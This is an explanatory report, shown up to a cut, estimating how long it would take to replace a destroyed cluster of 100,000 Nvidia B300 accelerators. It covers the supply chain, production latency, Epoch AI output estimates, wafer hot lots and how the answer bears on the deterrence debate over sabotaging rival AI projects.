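# How Long It Would Take to Replace 100,000 Destroyed AI Accelerators

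## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes its parts

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. Companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators in data centers and link them with fast networks into groups called clusters, so that they can share one large computation.

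Suppose a fire or an attack destroys a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and the owner has the money to replace them. Suppliers have already promised other customers the accelerators they will finish over the coming months, so the owner cannot get replacements just by paying for them. How long would the owner have to wait?

People ask how long replacement would take mostly because of a debate about sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can deter one another from a bid for dominance in AI because each could sabotage the other's AI projects, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. How strongly the threat deters depends on how long the loss would last. If the owner of a destroyed cluster can replace its accelerators within weeks, the attacker risks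 retaliation for a delay of only weeks, and a government that expects to recover that fast has little reason to hold back from such a bid. The threat deters much more strongly if the loss lasts a year or more, because rivals can go on training larger models in the meantime.

Replacement time depends first on what goes into an accelerator, since one missing part is enough to delay the whole product. Nvidia's B300, which the company also calls Blackwell Ultra, is a good example to follow through the factories.

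### The firms involved

Nvidia designs the B300 but owns no chip factories, a strategy it calls "fabless". It hires other companies for wafer fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly, and it buys some of the costlier inputs, such as memory and substrates, directly. Most of the company names below come from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* and from supply agreements that Nvidia (2026) announced in November.

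| Step | Firms that supply Nvidia | Where they mainly do this work |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Samsung for some other chips) | Taiwan, with newer TSMC plants in Arizona; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; Taiwan and Japan for Micron, a US company |
| Package substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea |
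| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | Taiwan and South Korea, with an Amkor site in Arizona |
| Assembly of boards, network parts and racks | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Fabrinet | Taiwan, China, Mexico, Thailand, the United States |

Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reported that Nvidia has billion-dollar deals with six suppliers that reserve capacity for it at nearly every stage of production, including substrates and chip testing. A rival designer, or a buyer who needs accelerators quickly, therefore finds much of the supply chain's capacity already reserved well before the finished accelerators appear.

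### Design and the logic dies

Design ends with the "tape-out," when engineers send the finished circuit layout to the factory. Clarke, citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reported in *Nvidia tapes-out B300 Blackwell, says report* that the B300 had reached this point. Its designers kept the earlier B200's manufacturing process but changed the circuits to get up to 50 percent more computing performance.

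A repeat order for B300s starts at the wafer, so the owner does not have to wait for any of this work again. That holds only while Nvidia's suppliers still make the B300, and Nvidia now aims to introduce a new computing platform every year. Nvidia says volume shipments of its next platform, Vera Rubin, began in the third quarter of 2026. The changeover is gradual. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, found that Taiwan's server makers were still shipping the older GB series, which includes the B300's rack, in August. An owner replacing a lost cluster might well end up with a newer model that uses different memory.

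A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimeters across for chips of this kind. A foundry manufactures chips that other firms design, and the foundry for the B300 is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its machines build up the circuits in layers. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away or deposit material according to the pattern, and then repeat the process with the next pattern. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles of circuitry, each called a die.

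The machine that projects the patterns can expose only a limited area at once, which engineers call the reticle. A B300 needs more circuitry than fits in that area, so Nvidia builds it from two reticle-sized dies. Nvidia explains in *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* that the dies have 208 billion transistors in total and are joined by a link fast enough for software to treat them as a single processor. TSMC makes the dies on its 4NP process. The research group Epoch AI places 4NP in TSMC's 5-nanometer family in its *Methodology* for estimating the parts AI chips consume. Many products other than AI accelerators also use wafers from this family.

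Yield is the fraction of dies on a wafer that pass their tests. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get larger, and is close to its lowest for reticle-sized dies, because a single speck of dust or flaw in the silicon can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

The number of wafers an order needs depends on yield. In Epoch AI's model, it equals the number of accelerators divided by the product of the number of accelerators whose dies fit on a wafer, the die yield, and the share of packages that survive packaging. To illustrate with round numbers, if a wafer holds 60 dies and 70 percent of them work, it gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators with two dies each. If 95 percent of packages survive, the wafer produces about 20 accelerators. At a die yield of 50 percent, it would produce about 14.

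Technicians test the dies while they are still on the wafer, then saw the wafer apart. Testing at this point saves money, because if a bad die were missed, the expensive memory packaged with it would be scrapped too.

### Memory

A processor this fast needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, because that memory sits on a separate circuit board, too far away and with too few connections. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips vertically and placing the stacks beside the processor, inside the same package.

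Memory manufacturers make Nvidia's HBM in their own factories at the same time as TSMC makes the logic dies. They build it from DRAM, the type of memory that computers and phones use. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical channels through each DRAM die, fills them with metal, grinds the die very thin, and bonds a dozen dies on top of one another over a base die that handles communication with the processor. Yield matters even more here, because one bad layer or bond can ruin the whole stack.

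Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM3E memory. Nvidia's post specifies eight stacks, each twelve dies high. A correction note at the foot of the post gives twelve stacks, but eight is almost certainly right, because the post also gives a total connection width of 8,192 bits and each HBM3E stack has a 1,024-bit connection. The earlier B200 also has eight stacks. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 that the firm removed from a working server design, and all eight of its stacks came from SK Hynix.

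Replacing 100,000 B300s would require 200,000 large logic dies, 800,000 stacks of HBM and, inside those stacks, 9.6 million DRAM dies, plus extras to cover failures.

Only three companies supply Nvidia with HBM, and it has been securing them as long-term suppliers. In June 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix to develop and supply new memory. Nvidia also counts Samsung as a supplier of HBM3E and its successor, HBM4, and the third supplier is Micron. If these three run short, a buyer cannot use another kind of memory, because the package only has places for HBM stacks.

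### Packaging and testing

TSMC joins the logic dies and the memory in a process it calls Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. It first sets the two logic dies and the eight memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of extremely fine wiring that carries signals between them. At this stage many interposers still form one wafer, hence "chip on wafer." Machines then cut the wafer up and mount each piece on a substrate, a sturdier base of copper wiring and insulating film. The substrate brings in power and spreads the interposer's microscopic contacts far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board to connect to them.

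Interposers come in more than one form. TechInsights found that TSMC used CoWoS-L for the B200, in which small silicon bridges provide the densest wiring. According to Epoch AI, TSMC introduced this form for Blackwell chips with several dies. Yields were low at first, but a design change fixed the main problem by late 2024. Epoch AI still assumes that CoWoS-L yields are somewhat below the 95 to 99 percent of the older CoWoS-S.

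In Epoch AI's model, a packaging failure also means losing the logic dies and memory, which are already attached by then. The order of the steps can also delay replacement, because packaging cannot begin until the HBM has arrived. Finished logic dies may sit waiting for memory, and finished memory may sit waiting for logic dies or a free packaging line. Substrates can cause similar delays. Under one of Nvidia's November agreements, Kinsus will expand substrate production at a Taiwanese plant specifically for Nvidia.

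TSMC shares this work with Amkor, an American company with large plants in Asia, and SPIL, a Taiwanese company. Both are adding advanced packaging capacity for Nvidia. Some packaging is moving to the United States. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, Amkor's site in Peoria, Arizona, is near TSMC's Arizona factories and could package their wafers without sending them to Asia. But most advanced packaging still takes place in Asia, so making logic dies in Arizona does not yet give the United States a domestic supply of accelerators.

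In the final test, technicians run the finished package under power and at working temperatures and check the processor, the memory and the connections between them. This report counts each package that passes as one accelerator.

### From accelerator to rack

An accelerator must be built into a larger system before a cluster owner can use it. In Nvidia's main product for large clusters, the GB300 NVL72, assemblers mount two B300 accelerators and one Nvidia Grace central processor on a unit that the company calls a superchip. They install 36 of these units in a rack, a steel cabinet roughly the size of a large refrigerator, along with switches that let all 72 accelerators exchange data. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 1,390 of these racks. Each B300 can draw up to 1,400 watts, so the accelerators in one rack can together use about 100 kilowatts, and the rack needs liquid cooling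 and its own heavy power equipment. Nvidia also offers a smaller system with eight B300s.

Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, and Wistron are among the manufacturers that do this assembly. Both are Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries, and according to The Next Web, a plant in Texas already assembles Grace Blackwell systems. A rack contains thousands of parts besides the accelerators, and a shortage of even a cheap one can stop a delivery. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia says that missing third-party components have at times held back sales of certain products.

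### Companies that sell accelerators and companies that keep them

Nvidia sells to all the major cloud providers, as well as to AI developers, other businesses and public bodies. Many of them get their systems through a server manufacturer or distributor. The owner of a destroyed Nvidia cluster is therefore one of many customers, which is a disadvantage when others ordered first. But it also means that a large number of nearly identical products are on their way to other customers, and Nvidia could in principle redirect some of them.

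Google and Amazon design accelerators chiefly for their own data centers, though they also buy Nvidia's. Google develops its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with help from outside firms that, according to Epoch AI, include Marvell and Alchip. If Google lost a TPU cluster, most of the TPUs in production would already be meant for Google, so it would have to divert chips from its own expansion rather than persuade a seller to put it ahead of other customers. An outside company that lost an Nvidia cluster could not count on buying TPUs or Trainium chips in bulk, and it would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware before using them.

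Export controls also limit which accelerators an owner can buy, depending on its country. Nvidia reported that by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, in January, US controls had effectively shut it out of China's market for data center computing. A Chinese owner would probably have to buy replacements from domestic designers such as Huawei, which rely on a separate and more constrained set of factories.

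Outside China, competing accelerators share suppliers. Google's and Amazon's chips, like Nvidia's, need advanced wafers from TSMC, CoWoS packaging and HBM, and Lee describes the same Taiwanese server industry building machines for all three companies' accelerators. Even Nvidia has no guarantee of being served first. It warns investors that suppliers could withdraw promised capacity and that foundries could put a competitor's orders ahead of its own.

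## What replacement time means and how 100,000 accelerators compare with world output

Replacement time runs from the day the owner loses the cluster to the day the last replacement accelerator is working in a data center. If the owner orders on the day of the loss, the total, T, is roughly the sum of four periods:

T = W + L + N/(s × R) + D

- W is the wait before suppliers start work on the owner's order.
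- L is production latency, the time one accelerator takes to pass from the start of its wafer to a finished, tested package.
- N is the number of accelerators the owner lost, R is the number that suppliers finish each day, and s is the share of those that goes to the owner. Dividing N by s × R gives the number of days between the first finished replacement and the last.
- D is the time it takes to deliver and install the final batch.

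As an example with invented round numbers, suppose the owner of 100,000 lost accelerators waits 60 days in the queue and production latency is 120 days. Suppliers finish 10,000 accelerators a day and the owner gets 10 percent of them, or 1,000 a day, so the full order takes another 100 days. Delivery and installation of the last batch add 20 days, for a total of 300. Doubling the owner's share would save 50 days, but suppliers would still not finish the owner's first accelerator until day 180.

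L drops to zero when the owner gets finished accelerators, either from a warehouse or from a shipment meant for another customer. In the example, that would cut the total to 180 days, or to 120 if the owner also skipped the queue. For partly built accelerators, L covers only the remaining steps. A logic die waiting for its memory has already spent its months in the wafer factory but still needs packaging and testing.

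The formula is an approximation, mainly because s and R do not stay constant for months. The stages also overlap. Installers can set up the first racks while TSMC is still making wafers for the last ones, so D covers only the final batch. If the installers in the example could handle only 500 accelerators a day, installation would limit the pace more than chip supply, and that stage would take 200 days instead of 100. If the fire also destroyed the building, the owner might have all the replacement accelerators but no place to install them.

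### When a cluster counts as replaced

People who agree on all the facts can still give very different replacement times for the same order, partly because some count to the first chip and others to the last. T always counts to the last chip. In the 300-day example, the first racks start work on day 200, and half the cluster is running by day 250. This partial capacity is useful to a company that uses its cluster to answer customers' requests, because a few racks can serve some customers on their own. A training run designed for all 100,000 accelerators has to wait until day 300, or start earlier and run more slowly.

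Replacement time also depends on whether the owner wants the same model or just the same computing power. Nvidia is gradually moving production from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, to Rubin, though Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognized any Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026. The Blackwell line is therefore likely to shrink, but an owner who accepts Rubin chips instead of B300s can draw on the growing line and probably needs fewer chips.

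A count of accelerators is a poor measure of computing power because models differ widely, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 B300s equal about 253,000. An owner who lost 100,000 H100s could match their computing power with about 40,000 B300s. In contrast, 100,000 of Google's small TPU v5e chips, a 2023 model, equal only about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

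Even H100-equivalents are a rough guide, since they rely on paper specifications. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a period in which its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An owner whose cluster mainly runs agents might therefore need fewer new chips to replace it than H100-equivalents suggest.

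The distinction between gross and net replacement changes the answer most. Gross replacement means refilling the destroyed cluster, even if other projects lose their chips. Net replacement means restoring the owner's total computing power to what it would have been without the loss.

An owner with 400,000 accelerators might expect 50,000 more each month for new sites. If it lost 100,000 at one site, it could refill that site with the next two months of deliveries.

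| Months after the loss | Total if nothing had happened | Total after the loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 (site full again) | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 700,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |

After two months the site is full and gross replacement is complete. But the owner is still 100,000 accelerators short overall, because it filled the site with deliveries meant for other sites. To make up the shortfall, it needs accelerators beyond those it had already ordered. With an extra 10,000 a month, net replacement would take ten months.

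So the right value of s depends on the question. For gross replacement, s is the whole share of output the owner can direct to the site, including its existing orders. For net replacement, s is only the extra share the owner obtains because of the loss. If it obtains none, net replacement never happens. If the owner persuades a supplier to divert another customer's chips, that customer is short instead, and the world stays 100,000 accelerators behind until suppliers make more than they had planned.

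The shortfall matters less over time if the owner is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing power available to OpenAI in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Losing 100,000 B300s would have removed about 15 percent of that. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it would have returned to its old total in about six weeks. A year after the loss, OpenAI would still have been 253,000 H100-equivalents short, less than 4 percent of what it would otherwise have had. A rival's advantage over a developer growing this fast is greatest in the first few weeks.

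### Epoch AI's estimates of world output

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so R has to come from estimates. Epoch AI publishes estimates by model and quarter.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue Nvidia reports for data center computing. It divides this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates that Nvidia sold about $23 billion of B300s at about $43,000 each, or 541,000 chips. Adding the B200 and older models brings the quarter's total to about 1.03 million Nvidia accelerators.

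Epoch AI uses a similar method for AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in selling accelerators to outside customers. For Google, it estimates how much the company pays Broadcom for TPUs and works out a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

Amazon's numbers have changed the most. The original data showed 575,000 Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025, which brought the five designers' total for that quarter to about 2.7 million accelerators. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in all. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March Epoch cut its estimate of that total from about 2.5 million to match. Epoch now estimates that Amazon's deliveries were about 650,000 in the second half of 2025. If half of those came in the third quarter, the five designers delivered about 2.45 million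 accelerators that quarter, which is a better figure to use than 2.7 million.

| Designer | Accelerators, third quarter of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Days of output equal to 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2.37 million | 9 |
| Google | 781,000 | 0.80 million | 12 |
| Amazon (revised) | 325,000 | 0.22 million | 28 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 0.13 million | 46 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 0.20 million | 81 |
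| All five | 2,452,000 | 3.72 million | 4 |

The last row is the least useful to an owner, since R should include only accelerators that the owner could buy and use. An Nvidia customer who would accept any of Nvidia's current models would need about 9 days of output. One who wanted only B300s would need about 17 days. A Chinese owner limited to Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, would need Huawei's entire production of that chip for about 61 days.

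In many of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges, the top is about twice the bottom, but its ranges for Nvidia are narrower. The range for B300s in that quarter is 461,000 to 638,000. 100,000 accelerators would be 10.5 days of output if the true count for every Nvidia model were at the bottom of its range, and 7.6 days if every count were at the top.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Huang was counting dies, and each package has two, so that is three million accelerators. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15 percent fewer. Its count for the previous generation, Hopper, is slightly higher than Nvidia's. Real output in late 2025 was therefore probably a little above the estimate, and 100,000 accelerators may have been closer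 to 8 days of output than 9.

Other limitations matter less here. Epoch AI tries to count accelerators when companies deliver them, so some of these chips were not yet running. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads Nvidia's sales evenly over the days of each financial quarter. The five-designer total also excludes smaller producers, such as China's Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in all of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the designers it does not track probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

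### Output in 2026

Juniewicz and You (2026), in Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year started in 2022 and so included the 2023 boom, when the rate was about sixfold. If the 2.5-fold trend held through the third quarter of 2026, the five designers delivered roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in that quarter. At that rate, the world would produce the computing power of 100,000 B300s in two and a half days.

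That does not mean the number of accelerators grew 2.5-fold. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and slightly fewer in the same quarter of 2025, but their total computing power nearly tripled because Blackwell chips replaced Hopper ones. Google's TPUs followed a similar path a year later. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August. That is 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, but hardly more than the 781,000 in the table for 2025. Their computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times the 2025 figure. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the two counts come from different versions of Epoch AI's model and cover slightly different months.

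Rapid growth in world output greatly helps an owner who wants to replace the lost computing power, but it may do little for one who needs the same number of chips.

For its latest quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent in a year, but gave no chip count. If Nvidia earned as much per accelerator as it had a year earlier, it sold about 2.2 million of them, or 24,000 a day. It probably earned more per accelerator. In Epoch AI's data, the average price of an Nvidia accelerator rose by more than 75 percent between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, as customers moved to the more expensive Blackwell models. Another increase that large would mean output of only about 14,000 a day. Actual output was probably between these two rates, because Rubin had only just begun to ship and most of the quarter's sales were presumably still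 Blackwell. At these rates, 100,000 accelerators equal between four and seven days of Nvidia's output in late 2026.

### From days of output to an owner's wait

No single buyer gets all of Nvidia's production. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an average of about 14 percent each. A buyer with 10 percent of Nvidia's output would therefore be one of the largest, and one with 5 percent would still be very large.

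At the 2025 rate of about 11,200 accelerators a day, a 10 percent share of output is about 1,120 a day, so replacing 100,000 accelerators takes about 89 days. The table gives this term of the formula, N/(s × R), for different shares and for a loss ten times as large.

| Loss and share of Nvidia's output | Days at the rate of the third quarter of 2025 | Days at the estimated rate of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
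| 100,000 accelerators, all output | 9 | 4 to 7 |
| 100,000 accelerators, 10 percent | 89 | 41 to 73 |
| 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent | 178 | 83 to 146 |
| One million accelerators, all output | 89 | 41 to 73 |
| One million accelerators, 10 percent | 891 | 410 to 730 |
| One million accelerators, 5 percent | 1,783 | 830 to 1,460 |

None of these figures includes the wait in the queue, production latency or installation. For the smaller loss, these delays can easily last as long as the time in the table, since making a chip from a bare wafer takes months. For a loss of one million, most of the wait depends on the buyer's share of output. Even with a tenth of Nvidia's 2025 output, the owner would have waited almost two and a half years.

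A company that already receives 10 percent of Nvidia's output could achieve gross replacement in 89 days at the 2025 rate by sending every delivery to the destroyed site. Net replacement in the same time would require an additional 10 percent of Nvidia's output.

Waits as long as those in the last two rows are too pessimistic if the owner only wants its computing power back, because output would grow in the meantime. When output grows at a steady rate, the third term of the formula becomes

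ln(1 + g × t)/g

where t is the wait in years at the starting rate, and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For 2.5-fold growth, g is about 0.92. Take an owner who has lost one million B300s and gets 5 percent of the computing power that Nvidia sells. At the rate of the third quarter of 2025, it would wait 5.4 years, slightly longer than the table's figure because a B300 is more powerful than the average Nvidia accelerator of that quarter. If Nvidia's output then grew as fast as the world's has, and the owner kept its 5 percent, the wait would fall to about 1.9 years. For 100,000 B300s and a 10 percent share, growth makes much less difference. The wait falls only from 98 days to 88, since output has little time to grow.

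### How large a loss this would be

In September 2024, the largest AI data center in the world was Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents and belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest data center has since doubled every seven months. Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, also owned by SpaceX, would have 1.1 million from July. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest in November.

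The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 B300s is equivalent to 253,000 H100s. It would have been the largest AI site in the world in spring 2025, but it is less than a quarter the size of Colossus 2. Losing a 100,000-chip cluster would no longer mean losing the world's leading AI site, as it would have about two years ago.

An owner would need about 435,000 B300s to match Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the owner received 10 percent of Nvidia's output, getting that many would take about 390 days at the 2025 rate, or 180 to 320 days at the late-2026 rate. These times again exclude any queue, production latency or installation.

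The computing power of the largest clusters has also been growing faster than world output, doubling every seven months compared with every nine. In the third quarter of 2024, Colossus 1 had as much computing power as the five designers together produced in about a week. Two years later, Colossus 2 equaled about 11 days of their output, if output followed Epoch AI's trend. If both trends continue, replacing the largest site will take more days of world output each year, even as accelerators become more plentiful.

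One million B300s equal about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI does not expect any single data center to reach that size until November 2027, so losing one million B300s in 2026 would mean losing several of the world's biggest sites together.

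## How long an accelerator takes, from wafer to working rack

B300 accelerators can be running in a data center about 30 weeks after TSMC starts the wafer for their logic dies, if the memory stacks are ready when needed. If the memory manufacturers must also start from scratch, it takes about 40 weeks. The table shows the faster case, for an owner who already has a building with enough power and cooling.

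| Step | Usual duration in weeks | Typical schedule, in weeks after the wafer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of the logic wafer | 12 to 17 | 0 to 14 |
| Wafer testing and dicing | 1 to 4 | 14 to 16 |
| HBM manufacture, in parallel | more than 26 | finished by 16 |
| CoWoS packaging and final test | 6 to 10 | 16 to 24 |
| Rack assembly and testing | 1 to 3 | 24 to 26 |
| Shipping | about 1 | 26 to 27 |
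| Installation and burn-in | 2 to 4 | 27 to 30 |

Production latency ends with the final test, so in this schedule it is about 24 weeks, or 168 days, which is about 48 days longer than the 120 days invented for the earlier 300-day example. Published estimates support the durations up to the final test, but those for racks are only rough allowances.

### Fabrication

Fabrication time is roughly the number of layers on the wafer multiplied by the days each layer takes. Engineers count layers by photomasks, the plates that hold the circuit patterns, because each mask means another round of coating, exposure and etching. A modern 5-nanometer design at TSMC has about 81 masks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. An average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take about 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. So an average factory would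 need about 12 to 17 weeks, and one of the best a little over nine.

Semiconductor Engineering's article, written before 5-nanometer production began, forecast 100 layers and 100 days. The forecast assumed factories would not use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print a pattern in one exposure where older machines have to split it across several masks. TSMC does use it, which helps explain why the real number of masks is lower.

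*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, gives a second estimate, with an average of about 12 weeks for all kinds of chips and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. With 81 layers, 14 to 20 weeks works out to 1.2 to 1.7 days per layer. The upper end is probably too slow for a B300 now, because factories get faster as a process matures and TSMC has been running its 5-nanometer family for years. Fourteen weeks is a reasonable middle value. Chips made on TSMC's newer 3-nanometer processes, such as Google's TPU v7, may take somewhat longer, since each finer process has tended to need more steps.

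### From finished wafer to finished accelerator

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. It counts from completion because it estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC reports on the basis of shipped wafers. The 10 weeks therefore exclude the time TSMC takes to fabricate the wafer.

Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes the first one to four of those weeks. The dies then enter the CoWoS line, and from there Epoch AI allows about eight weeks, with a range of 6 to 10, for packaging, final assembly and testing. It starts this second count there because analysts estimate CoWoS supply as monthly capacity, and a package uses capacity for as long as it is in the line.

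In an earlier note, Epoch AI put logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, without specifying whether that was its start or end. The figure makes sense as the midpoint of fabrication. If a wafer takes 12 weeks to make and leaves the factory 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, it is half finished 16 weeks before shipment. Treating 16 weeks as the whole production latency would underestimate it by about two months.

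The eight-week estimate for packaging is less certain than the fabrication time. Epoch AI takes it from a general source on electronic components, and TSMC does not publish how long packaging takes on its CoWoS line. *Understanding Lead Times*, from the trade association ECIA, gives four to eight weeks for assembling and testing chips in general. CoWoS has more steps than ordinary packaging, so it plausibly takes close to eight weeks or slightly longer.

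### Memory and the longest chain

Manufacturers build HBM in parallel with the logic dies, but it takes longer. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (Wu, 2024) puts its production cycle at more than two quarters, from wafer start to final packaging. That is one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers.

If the memory manufacturers and TSMC start on the same day, the logic dies are ready for packaging in week 16, but the memory doesn't arrive until about week 26. This delay of about 10 weeks raises production latency from 24 weeks to about 34. For an order that starts from scratch, the longest sequence of steps is therefore memory production, packaging, the final test and rack assembly.

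This is somewhat uncertain, because "final packaging" could mean packaging the whole accelerator instead of just the memory stack. The memory chain would then take a little over 26 weeks, about the same as the logic chain. Either way, Nvidia buys memory in advance, and an owner whose supplier already has enough HBM only has to wait for the logic.

### Moving some wafers to the front

A foundry can make selected wafers much faster than usual, because a wafer spends most of its time in the factory waiting for a machine. Factories move wafers in groups called lots, usually of 25. Even if a machine takes a minute per wafer, no wafer can move on until all 25 are done. The lot then joins the queue for the next machine, and this happens hundreds of times.

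On the SemiWiki forum, a user called jms_embedded combined published figures to estimate that a layer taking one or two days gets only 5 to 16 hours of processing, because total time is typically three to five times processing time. A forum post is weak evidence, but simulations give similar ratios. In *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one type of lot took 2.6 times its theoretical minimum under the best scheduling method and 3.7 to 3.8 times under two others, so better scheduling alone saved about 30 percent.

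Queues are long because the machines are expensive and factories keep them busy. The simplest model of a queue, with one machine and lots arriving at random, shows how quickly the waiting grows:

time at the machine = processing time/(1 − u)

Here u is the fraction of time the machine is in use. At two-thirds, each lot takes three times its processing time, at 80 percent five times, and at 90 percent ten times. Real factories do better than this because several machines can usually share the work, but their queues also grow sharply as they approach full use. A foundry could shorten everyone's wait by starting fewer wafers. EmbeddedRelated points out that this gets a factory close to its minimum time but lowers its production rate, so an owner who needs 100,000 accelerators would gain little from it.

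Foundries give priority to a few lots, called hot lots. INFICON's *New Metric* describes two main kinds. Regular hot lots go to the front of each queue but still wait for the machine to finish what it is doing. For higher-priority "hand carry" lots, operators often hold machines idle before the lot arrives and may interrupt a machine's setup for other work. Often one person on each shift is responsible for following a single lot through the factory. Both kinds wait less than ordinary lots but still go through every processing step.

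Foundries keep their cycle times secret, so the time a hot lot saves can only be estimated roughly. A factory that finishes 81 layers in 14 weeks averages 1.2 days per layer. If processing takes up a fifth to a third of those 14 weeks, even a lot that never waited would need about three to five weeks. A hot lot that averaged 0.6 days per layer would take seven weeks, half the usual time. That would cut production latency from 24 weeks to about 17 if the memory is ready by then; otherwise the hot lots would have to wait for it.

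Speeding up hot lots delays other customers' lots, because machine hours are limited. Keeping a machine idle for a hot lot also wastes some of those hours. In the simulations in *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, both the average time for ordinary lots and its variability rose sharply as the share of hot lots grew. Beyond some share, hot lots would also start queuing behind each other.

At the illustrative yield of 20 B300s per wafer, 100,000 accelerators would need about 5,000 logic wafers, or 200 lots. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers from its 5-nanometer family in the fourth quarter of 2025. If each took 14 weeks to make, about 620,000 were in production at any time, and the order would be less than 1 percent of them. TSMC would still have to spread the starts over a few weeks so that the hot lots did not all reach the same machines at once. An order for one million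 accelerators would be about 8 percent of the wafers in production, enough to delay many other customers.

Nvidia has bought this kind of priority before. In 2023, DIGITIMES reported that a wave of Nvidia orders for "super hot runs" had brought TSMC's 5-nanometer lines close to full capacity. The lines evidently had spare capacity when the orders came in, which made it easier for TSMC to prioritize them.

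The premium for a hot run is unlikely to deter an owner in a hurry. Fudzilla, citing the bank JPMorgan, reported that some TSMC customers were paying up to double the normal price for hot runs. Epoch AI puts an ordinary 4-nanometer wafer at about $18,500, so doubling the price of 5,000 wafers would add about $93 million. That is about 2 percent of the roughly $4.3 billion the accelerators would cost at the estimated 2025 price.

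### Taking over chips already in production

An owner can save more time by taking over chips that a factory has already started. According to ECIA, suppliers fill most chip orders in less than a full manufacturing cycle because they keep stocks of finished chips and of completed wafers, known as a die bank. Partly made chips can also shorten the wait. Large orders often exceed these stocks and take the full cycle, but Nvidia's production line is long enough to hold a very large number of unfinished accelerators.

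The wait depends on how far along the chip is. These times assume a 14-week fabrication and memory already on hand.

| Where the chip is when the owner takes it over | Weeks until it is a finished accelerator |
|---|---|
| Blank wafer | 24 |
| Halfway through fabrication | 17 |
| Logic wafer just completed | 10 |
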